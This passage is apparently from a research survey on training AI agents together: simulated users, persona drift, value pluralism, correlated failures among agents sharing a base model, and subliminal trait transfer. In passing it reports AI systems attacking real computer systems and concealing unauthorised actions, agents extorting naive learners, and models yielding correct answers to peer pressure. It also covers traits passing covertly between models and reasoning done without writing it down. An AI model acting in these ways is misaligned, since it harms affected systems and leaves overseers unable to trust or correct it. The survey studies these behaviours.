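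For example, suppose the measure compares only message length, and three real users write 5, 10 and 30 words per message. If all three personas write 10 words, each matches a real user exactly, but the real users are 5, 0 and 20 words from the nearest persona, so the total error is $25/3+0\approx8.3$. Personas that write 5, 12 and 28 words have an error of only $4/3+4/3\approx2.7$, although two of them match nobody exactly. The measure therefore penalises personas that are realistic but identical, as well as personas that fool the classifier by behaving in ways no person does.

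In blind tests, people judged the resulting simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice the rate for the default simulators. Agents trained with these personas also succeeded 23% more often with live users than agents trained with the defaults. Together with Yu and colleagues' human study, this result is good evidence that varied simulated users can prepare an agent for real ones.

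Having more simulators may matter less than having realistic ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a single simulator on human conversations and rewarded it for showing 13 realistic patterns of behaviour at suitable moments. It then froze the simulator and used it to train agents in eight environments. These agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with all nine unfamiliar simulated users. Coaching based on private thoughts the simulator generated improved them further. *UserRL* (2025) also found that a cheaper open model could play the user in training and produce skills that carried over. One frozen simulator may therefore be enough for some purposes if it doesn't always react in the same way.

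Making simulated users more difficult does not always help either. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made simulated users less informative by hiding each sentence of their replies from the agent with a fixed probability. The simulator received no information about which sentences were hidden. The table gives success rates (%) for a 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

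| Training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| With full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| With 40% hidden | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Agents trained with difficult users did no better with such users than agents trained with ordinary ones. Any gain from mixing users of different difficulty, or from increasing the difficulty gradually, was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Prompting an agent to ask for missing details made it ask five times as often, but didn't help either.

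Changing how the agent learned did help. Bao and colleagues had it write down before each action what the task required, what was still missing and how it was filling the gap. The training algorithm could then compare attempts that had reached the same situation and reward the step that led to a better result. A smaller model trained this way with difficult users scored 76.8% with them on ToolWOZ, 4.8 points more than with ordinary training.

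These results show that a training partner can be difficult without teaching the agent much. They don't contradict the findings on personas, because a sceptical or impatient partner still has the information the agent needs and requires a different approach, whereas hiding a sentence takes that information away.

### Drift and conformity in group discussion

A model may play a persona convincingly for one message but drift from it over a long conversation. Kang and colleagues list this drift among the known faults of assistants that play people. They also cite research that traced the loss of variety to an "assistant axis" in a model's internal activity, which persists even when a prompt assigns a different persona. The prompt therefore doesn't fully replace the role the model learned in post-training.

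In a group, the other speakers can also weaken a persona. Suppose five copies of one model play residents discussing a new road, and after twenty messages the farmer sounds like everyone else. The farmer may have drifted back towards the assistant's voice, which could happen in any long conversation, or conformed to the other four. To tell which, a developer could interview the farmer alone for the same number of messages. Any change that appears only in the group is probably due to the other speakers. Some of that change may be reasonable, since a farmer who hears a good argument should sometimes change position.

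Discussion can reduce variety even when agents aren't playing characters. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues studied groups of agents that generate ideas together and found that stronger, more heavily aligned models added less and less diversity. Srivastava and colleagues' debating agents often gave up correct answers because of what their peers said. Agents would probably give up a persona's opinions at least as easily, because those opinions have no correct answer to support them.

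Training against another agent can help an agent play a role more convincingly. In *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025), a simulator learned to play users of mental-health chatbots while a second model learned to tell its conversations from real ones. After three rounds, the second model had become much worse at telling them apart. The realism was probably genuine, because the simulated users also ran into problems with different chatbots at rates that correlated strongly with those of real users. Without that evidence, the result could have meant that the simulator had only learned to exploit the second model's weaknesses.

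This partly supports the idea that agents play a role better after other agents have challenged them in it. But the second model only checked whether the simulator resembled a real user, and did not try to change its opinions. To prepare a persona for group discussion, a developer would have to train it with peers that try to change its opinions, then test it with peers it hasn't trained with.

### Whether a role reaches an agent's values

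A simulated customer can be a useful training partner if it behaves impatiently when prompted to, even if it has no lasting tendency to be impatient. Ten such customers provide behavioural diversity, but they may all share the values and blind spots of the model that plays them. An agent that will act for people over a long period is a harder case, because a developer would want its honesty or caution to persist outside the situations in which it was trained.

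Role theory, from social psychology and sociology, explains why this may not happen. It holds that much of people's behaviour depends on the expectations attached to a social position, such as parent, employee or friend. A manager who is strict at work may be indulgent at home, and you couldn't predict one from the other. In the same way, an agent that learned to be a cautious financial adviser in conversation might trade recklessly when it controls an account and has nobody to advise, because training changed its behaviour in one role without changing how it weighs risk.

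Other agents also help create a role by rewarding some behaviour and resisting other behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with their equals but extorted naive learners, so their cooperation was closer to a role than to a general value. The comparison with people is limited, however, because a person carries the same memories and reputation from one role to the next, which encourages consistency, while a model often starts a conversation with neither.

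Models do not always act in the role that developers have trained them to play. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Neither behaviour fits the role of a helpful and honest assistant, though these incidents don't establish why the models departed from this role. Lindsey argues that developers increasingly need to study models' internal workings to understand such behaviour and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. This suggests that developers cannot yet reliably predict how far character training will generalise.

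Character training may still have some broad effects. Researchers gave models from four companies more than 300,000 questions in which values conflicted, and each model had its own pattern of priorities, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. All the models play much the same role of helpful assistant, so the role evidently doesn't explain these differences. They may come from deliberate character training or from other parts of the models' development. The questions also tested only what the models said, not how they acted.

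Reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal whether it has internalized a role. Lindsey warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's team is therefore working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity. A developer can also test behaviour by removing the prompt that describes the role, giving the agent a different job, and penalizing it for acting as the role requires. If the agent still behaves the same way, the training has probably changed more than the role it plays.

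## Whether training together keeps values plural

Even if developers could reliably train values into an agent, they would still have to decide which values. People disagree about euthanasia, free speech and the use of scarce housing, and often more facts wouldn't settle the argument. Pluralism is meant to keep AI systems from giving everyone one side's answer, but researchers use the word to mean several things.

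### Four kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism that a single model can have. Suppose a town is debating whether to ban cars from its centre, and 60% of residents favour the ban.

- A model with Overton pluralism gives one answer that sets out the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
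- A steerable model can answer faithfully from a perspective that the user chooses, such as that of a shopkeeper who depends on passing trade.
- A model with distributional pluralism matches the population's spread of views. If many people asked for its opinion, it would favour the ban about 60% of the time.

A group of agents can be plural in a fourth way, with each agent keeping its own priorities no matter who is asking. One might put clean air first and another might put local trade first. Some people hope that training agents together will produce this value diversity.

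A system can have one kind of pluralism without the others. A model might explain both sides of the car ban well and still favour drivers every time it controls the traffic lights. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that covering many views is not enough if a model agrees with whoever it is talking to. On this account, a pluralist model must also keep disagreement visible and hold a view under pressure. If it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a good reason or just to please them.

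Ordinary post-training tends to reduce pluralism within a model. According to the thesis *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, training base models to follow instructions makes them worse at adopting a perspective and at matching a population's spread of answers. A method called Spectrum Tuning improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism, so developers can recover some of the lost pluralism without training a population of agents.

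### The case for agents that differ

Some approaches to AI alignment assume that rational agents would eventually agree on ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this the axiom of rational convergence and consider it doubtful and unnecessary. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and want AI systems to fit the norms of particular communities, with many centres of authority instead of one. The dispute affects how developers should interpret agreement among their agents, which may be a sign of moral progress if convergence is real but may otherwise only mean that the agents share a bias.

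Singer and Garzino Demo defend variety on different grounds, arguing that a diverse scientific community searches more widely and keeps unpopular ideas alive for longer. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid for ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. A community can also divide its work between cautious and speculative members, while a single investigator finds it hard to be both. But ten agents that all want to cure ulcers could still pursue rival theories, so the argument supports varied methods and beliefs more directly than varied values.

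*Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* argues that complete alignment is impossible, so people should rely on many different AI systems to keep one another in check. It uses "agentic neurodivergence" to mean competing AI systems whose goals are unrelated or only partly overlap, and which are not fully aligned with people. The argument starts from theorems by Gödel and Turing about the limits of proof and computation. According to the paper, any generally intelligent system must be able to carry out any computation, so nobody can fully predict or constrain it, and any system built to control it would have the same limits.

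The theorems do not support such a strong conclusion. Turing showed that no single procedure can predict the behaviour of every possible program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and a system may behave well even if nobody can prove that it will.

The proposal also relies on the agents being independent. If each of three agents has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 0.1%. If they inherit the same fault from one base model, that chance could be close to 10%. Adding agents raises the chance that at least one is harmful, to about 65% with ten independent agents. Variety therefore protects people only if the other agents are willing and able to stop the harmful one.

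The experiments in the same paper used existing models without training them. The models discussed ten ethical and political questions while provocateurs tried to push them towards extreme positions. A human provoked the proprietary models, while two other open models with subversive instructions provoked the open ones. The open models expressed a wider range of views, but two of them, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the subversive agents. The proprietary models mostly resisted the human and agreed with one another. Models that can express more varied views may also be easier to sway, though the comparison is rough because the two groups faced different provocateurs.

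Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from a research organisation, tries to estimate how much variety would be best. Its model concerns people who hold power after a rapid advance in AI, not AI agents. In one version, a few people are strongly committed to the correct values, a few rivals have ambitious goals that conflict with those values, and everyone else is easily satisfied. The first two groups divide the resources that nobody else wants. The value of the future is then

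$$\frac{B}{B+R},$$

where $B$ is the number of people committed to the correct values and $R$ the number of rivals. Suppose each kind makes up one person in 10,000. The expected value is about 1% of the maximum with 100 powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with a million. Adding people helps mainly by making it likely that someone has the right values at all.

More people can also make a shared project worthwhile. If each person values a common good only a thousandth as much as their favourite cause, contributing to it makes sense only if at least a thousand people agree to contribute. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. When Forethought adds such people to the first model, increasing the number of powerholders beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good.

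The essay's models suggest that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, though this depends heavily on guesses. The essay's overall best guess is higher, partly because the models leave out other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random. Ten thousand agents trained from the same base model would probably differ much less, so they would provide fewer of the benefits of having many powerholders.

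### What competition does to values

Agents that begin with different values may not keep them once they compete. In the essay "Meditations on Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander worried that fierce competition would strip away every value that doesn't help its holder survive and multiply. In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others.

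One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. In AlphaStar's StarCraft league, exploiter agents similarly specialised against the main agents.

Plankton presumably have no values, as Millidge acknowledges, so they are evidence only that competition can preserve different ways of surviving. But Millidge also argues that competition produced human values such as kindness, because groups that cooperate do better than individuals who don't. For this to happen, agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and memories of how others have treated them. They must also be unable to calculate the best moment to cheat, so that they rely on simple rules such as "do not steal". AI agents might not meet these conditions. One might become far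 more powerful than the rest, several might merge into one, or they might be clever enough to work out when cheating would benefit them.

If the conditions do hold, they should favour much the same cooperative values in every agent. Millidge's argument therefore gives more reason to hope that competing agents will be decent than that their values will stay plural. Commenters on the published transcript doubted even that the agents would be decent, since AI agents could develop trust and affection for one another without extending them to humans.

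The developer's reward determines what survives training, as it determined which internal rewards survived among the Capture the Flag agents. A strategy can earn more reward in a game against other agents because it is unusual, but being unusual gives no advantage if every agent takes the same test.

A developer can choose a selection rule that protects variety. *EvoPref* (2026) evolves a population of differently aligned language models, judging them on several objectives at once and keeping an archive of varied solutions. The population covered 82.5% of preferences, compared with 70.0% for a standard training method, and collapsed about half as often. The variety survived because the developers selected for it, so the result doesn't suggest that competition would preserve variety without such a rule.

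### When discussion erases differences

Agents can also lose their differences by talking. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three existing models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) discuss 1,000 everyday disputes in pairs. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each discussion lasted up to four rounds, and in each round both models gave a verdict and an explanation at the same time. A separate model then listed up to five values behind each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy.

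The researchers measured how far two lists overlapped by dividing the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across both lists. Two lists of five with three values in common score $3/7$, or 0.43. When a pair began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the average overlap rose by 30–60%. When the models never agreed, it rose by only 6–17%. These increases do not prove that any model changed its priorities, because models that reach the same verdict will naturally give similar reasons for it.

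GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes with Claude and 0.6% with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28–41%. They often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty.

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict much more often when the models answered in turn. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of the discussions ended in agreement after one round, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. When all three models took turns, they agreed on nearly every dispute. The order also affected which verdict they agreed on, and speaking order is a poor reason for one set of values to prevail.

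Each model would start a new conversation with the same parameters as before. But some of the debate methods described earlier train models on a group's agreed answers. If developers did this with moral questions, a temporary agreement could cause a lasting loss of variety.

### One model with many voices

Developers may not need a group of agents if they only want users to hear several views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to include several perspectives in each answer without being prompted to. Their method, OP-GRPO, rewards the model for covering views that people really hold and for making each view distinct, so repeating one opinion in different words earns little reward. To measure coverage, they trained a separate model to score how closely the views in an answer matched human ones.

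A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 37.4% higher, in relative terms, than a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model, and 19.1% higher than a system built from separate modules. The trained models tended to write shorter answers than the comparison models, so they were not covering more views just by writing more.

Having one model write several views is an efficient way to achieve Overton pluralism, and it weakens the case for a population that only presents different opinions. But a model that describes a view well may never act on it. A single model may also misrepresent several views in the same way, because it writes all of them. A group of agents would add something if its members made different choices when they had to act.

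### Groups assembled from existing models

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) describes the AI Council, a system in which language models debate a policy and then vote on it. Three agents each argue for one option. Seven evaluators then read the debate and separately rank the options. A prompt gives each evaluator a value to prioritise, such as security, simplicity or performance.

Sela ran 120 deliberations, half on child welfare and half on housing. In some, the small model Mistral-7B played every role. In the others, each evaluator was a different small model, and the seven models came from five organisations. Sela measured how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were, on a scale from 0% (an even split) to 100% (a unanimous vote).

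| | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| One model in every role | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| A different model for each evaluator | 46.1% | 22.9% |
| Different models, weighted by how well their reasoning fitted their assigned value | 40.8% | 26.6% |

In the child welfare debates, the most popular option received an average of 5.6 out of seven votes with one model and 4.5 with different models. In the housing debates, the average fell from 4.5 to 3.4. The overall winner also changed more often in the housing debates. Public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs, but with different models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with 5 ties. In the child welfare debates, intensive family support still won 32 of the 35 runs with different models, probably because it offered families more resources than the alternatives.

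The drop in concentration is large, but it may not all come from mixing models. Mistral-7B was the only model Sela tested in every role, and another model might have divided its votes more evenly. Sela also matched models to roles after testing which values their language tended to reflect, so the mixed group had an advantage besides its variety.

Some of the disagreement may also have come from models that failed to keep to their assigned values. Three evaluators were told to prioritise security, but one often drifted towards arguments about performance. To check for this, Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score how well each evaluator's reasoning fitted its assigned value. Giving more weight to the better-fitting evaluators reduced concentration in child welfare but slightly increased it in housing, where the two most faithful perspectives both tended to favour deregulation. In pairs of values that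 ought to conflict, both sides reasoned faithfully only about half the time.

It was important that the evaluators never saw one another's votes. In an earlier design, Sela showed them the others' criticisms, and many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. These small models either kept their position unchanged or abandoned it, and even one opposing argument could make them abandon it. When Sela instead asked them to check their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten runs.

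In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) put ten identical copies of Claude 2.1 in a simulated cocktail party for 30 rounds and let them choose whom to talk to. The copies increasingly returned to familiar partners. The content of conversations between close partners drifted away from the group's average, while conversations between looser acquaintances became more alike.

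The researchers then had the agents write sentences from sets of unrelated words. Pairs that had formed naturally wrote slightly more varied sentences than a single agent, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Pairing the agents furthest apart in the social network produced a clearer gain in variety.

The agents also played a game in which two players each receive \$100 and can put any amount into a shared pot. The pot grows by 30%, and the players split it equally. Each dollar a player contributes returns only 65 cents to that player, but the pair earns the most in total if both contribute everything. Agents with no shared history contributed \$72.50 on average, while two pairs from the party contributed \$87.80 and \$97. After meeting a player who gave nothing, the party agents reduced their contributions by much less than the agents with no shared history did.

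The party made the agents' conversations more varied, but it seems to have moved their behaviour in the game towards a single norm of cooperation, so it is weak evidence that interaction makes values plural. Nobody had changed the agents' parameters, so the ten copies differed only in their conversation histories and would be identical again without them. Lai and colleagues also warn that close groups of agents could become echo chambers that spread false beliefs.

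Using different agents may still help people stay different from one another. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the variety of stories that people write with AI agents. When all the agents behaved the same way, the predicted variety fell as more people used one. With a mix of agents, most of the predicted variety remained, even when the agents strongly influenced the stories. These results are about variety in fiction, which is not the same as variety in values.

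### Training on conflicts of value

Two other methods train models on conflicting values or preferences, but both end with a single model. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. The two copies were given opposed personas from a set of 25 pairs, such as one that minimised cost and one that maximised quality. They discussed one of 1,100 dilemmas for up to seven turns. Another model scored any plan they agreed on from 0 to 5, and the reward was zero if they did not agree.

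During training, the rate of agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and negotiations became shorter on average. A judge model rated the trained model's resolutions better than the original's in 57–63% of the comparisons with a clear winner. A model trained towards the same objective without negotiation did worse than the original, winning 40–42%. Practice with opposed personas seems to have taught the model something about resolving conflicts, though the researchers did not test which part of the training was responsible.

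The method teaches compromise and does little to preserve different values. One model plays both personas, and the training scores every agreement by the same mixture of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It gives no reward for a principled refusal to agree. In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily, which satisfies both if the client is willing, but otherwise the therapist still has to choose. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may be a sign of premature compromise, and that training one model against itself may limit the variety of negotiating strategies.

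The other method, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues' *EGGROLL-IPO*, trains one model on the preferences of many people. It builds on EGGROLL, which comes from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). EGGROLL makes many slightly altered versions of a model, scores each one, and changes the original by a weighted average of the alterations. One experiment used more than a million versions at once. The versions are used only to improve the original and are not kept as separate agents. Each version needs to return only a single number, which makes it practical for many people to contribute computing power and their own preferences.

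The next problem is how to combine those preferences. Suppose three of five people rank option A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. Under Borda scoring, a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1. B wins by 7 points to 6, even though a majority prefers A to B. Removing C makes A win, even though nobody ranks C first. Lamerton and colleagues show that simple ways of combining preferences amount to Borda scoring. They aim instead for the maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the options that no other set would beat in a majority vote on average.

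In this example, the maximal lottery always chooses A. If the preferences instead form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it gives each of the three options an equal chance. In three controlled experiments, the paper's method did better than a simpler preference score. It may be a fairer way to make a shared decision, but it does not preserve everyone's values, because the two people who rank A last would still get A every time.

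None of these experiments trained a population of separate agents and then tested whether their values stayed different. The evidence that mixing models helps comes from groups that developers assembled after training. The training that dealt directly with value conflicts either rewarded agreement or combined people's preferences in one model.

### Shared limits, with variety inside them

Developers could hold every agent to a few shared limits, such as never deceiving users or taking over other systems, and let the agents' priorities vary within those limits. Millidge similarly suggests that different developers could align agents to different values, as long as those values overlapped enough to be good for people. If most agents met this standard, they would have strong reasons to band together against a dangerous one.

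Developers would have to enforce the limits separately from the competition for reward. Suppose one agent earns 10 points by misleading customers and an honest agent earns 8. With a 1-point penalty for deception, the dishonest agent still wins and gets copied. If the program removes deceptive agents before ranking the rest, honest agents with different priorities compete only with one another. This works only if the developers can detect the deception. Limits can also remove the variety they are meant to allow. For example, a ban on recommending risky investments would make a bold adviser and a cautious one behave much alike.

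Someone also has to set the limits. Lamerton and colleagues note that AI companies now write the constitutions for their own models, and argue that this is an organisational choice rather than a technical necessity. Leibo and colleagues prefer many centres of authority, which would give communities more say but also require a way to settle conflicts between them.

Consulting the public leaves the organisers with a lot of influence. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines how technical decisions, such as the choice of rating scale, affect whose preferences a model follows. The choice of answers to rate also matters, because people cannot express a preference for different values if every answer reflects the same ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that prompting a model for dissimilar answers greatly improved how well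 training methods learned people's differing preferences. The resulting dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

Even a well-run vote could produce limits that a minority finds oppressive. So before voting on the limits, people would have to decide which matters a majority may settle for everyone and which to leave to each community or user.

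## Why agents trained alike fail alike

Developers often have several agents vote on an answer or check one another's work. This catches a mistake only if some of the agents don't make it. Agents may share a mistake because they learned from the same text, started from the same base model, were scored by the same judge, adapted to the same partners or copied one another. Some tasks are also misleading enough that almost all agents get them wrong, whatever their training.

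### What shared failures do to a vote

Suppose five agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5\approx 0.942.$$

Suppose that on half of the questions the agents all succeed or all fail together. On those questions the vote is only as accurate as a single agent, so across all questions the majority is right $(0.942+0.8)/2=87.1\%$ of the time. If the agents always succeed or fail together, the majority is right 80% of the time.

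| Agents' errors | Majority is right | All five are wrong | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.2% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| Shared on half of the questions | 87.1% | 10.0% | 84.9% |
| Always shared | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

Adding agents doesn't solve this. If their errors were independent, a large enough group would almost always be right. But if the agents are all right or all wrong together on half of the questions, no group can exceed 90% accuracy, because on those questions a group is no more accurate than a single agent.

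Unanimous agreement also becomes much weaker evidence. An answer that all five agents give is almost certainly right if their errors are independent, but wrong about 15% of the time if they share half of their failures. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that such a failure looks like corroboration to an overseer. It recommends treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign.

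### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote software that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Across a million random test cases, the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict.

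The programmers didn't have to copy one another for this to happen. As Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains, Eckhardt and Lee traced it to inputs that are hard for everyone. If $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ are the chances that two separately written programs fail on input $x$, then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[a(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[b(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(a(X),b(X)\big).$$

Suppose each program fails on 1% of easy inputs and 39% of hard ones, and half of the inputs are hard. Each program then fails 20% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail together 4% of the time, but they actually do so $(0.01^2+0.39^2)/2$, or about 7.6%, of the time. The covariance can also be negative if inputs that are hard for one program are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller showed that programs developed by different methods can therefore do better than programs that fail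 independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. It used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 preliminary tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

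Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, while the one through all three points has a radius of about 5. Programs in all three languages and from several agent tools got these conditions wrong.

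Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and a group failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting helped much less with the common mistake, because a program that avoids it is outvoted when the other two make it.

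Using different models helps, but only to a limited extent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs from a mix of models raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. No mixed group did better than the best single model.

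The programs' failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where people often most want a second opinion. Failures that looked different could also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. A developer who compared only the failed tests would have overestimated how different the programs were.

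Pairing an AI-written program with a human-written one may prevent more failures than pairing it with another AI-written one. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired programs by 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to a contest website years earlier. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed. On one problem, they compared pairs drawn from programs that failed on average once in 100,000 inputs. Pairs of one human and one AI program failed 407 times less often than a single program, compared with 212 times for two human programs and 119 times for two AI programs.

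On another problem, some groups of human–AI pairs did better than they would have if their programs had failed independently. Commercial models easily handled 3,725 of that problem's 5,000 inputs, although human-written programs failed on each of them about 43% of the time. These figures overstate the practical benefit, because when two programs disagree, something still has to determine which is right. But they suggest that producing programs in a different way can matter more than producing more of them.

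### What siblings inherit

Sibling agents face the same difficulties in a task, and they also share a base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases to find out how much of a model's behaviour comes from its base. One is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same.

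Researchers took two base models that had developed different biases after fine-tuning, and trained each on its own fine-tuning data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds. If the biases came mainly from the fine-tuning data, models trained on the same data should have resembled each other most. Instead, models with the same base were more alike. The researchers trained adapters in this experiment, which might have exaggerated the base model's influence, but fully fine-tuned versions of two other models supported the same conclusion.

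A developer may try to make agents built on the same base model differ by fine-tuning each on its own data. The agents' outputs may then diverge while they keep the same biases, though fine-tuning can change how strongly a bias shows.

Models from different companies can share faults too, because they learn from much of the same public text. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% had security flaws and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem also argues that a checker trained on the same material as a builder is less likely to flag a flawed pattern that it often writes itself, because the pattern looks normal to it. Researchers have measured related effects between pairs of models, but Ghanem only hypothesizes that agents which build, defend and test software all fail together.

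### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Siblings can also acquire traits from one another through data that seem to have nothing to do with those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Prompt a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
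2. Discard any response that contains something other than numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without showing it the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats much more often than before. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

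Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the common starting point. In a simplified version, teacher and student both start with parameters $\theta$, and the teacher's preference changes its parameters by a small amount $\delta$. On any input $x$, this changes the teacher's output by about $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its parameters move by $\eta J(x)^{\top}J(x)\delta$. The part of this step that lies along the teacher's own change is proportional to

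$$\delta^{\top}J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta=\lVert J(x)\delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least does not move away from it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts with different parameters from the teacher's, its outputs respond differently and the argument no longer holds.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues looked for this change inside the models. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour towards some trait. They found that the prompt about cats acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. They argue that the effect doesn't pass between unrelated models because those models represent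 the same trait in different directions.

Later experiments give conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile product of adapter training. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training. Without that prompt the rate was 13%, close to the 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of an adapter. Populations of adapters would therefore be more susceptible, but a change of prompt might hide a trait that one agent had picked up from another.

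Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the parameters, and also between models that shared no starting weights. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student, and the median increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase (percentage points) |
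|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

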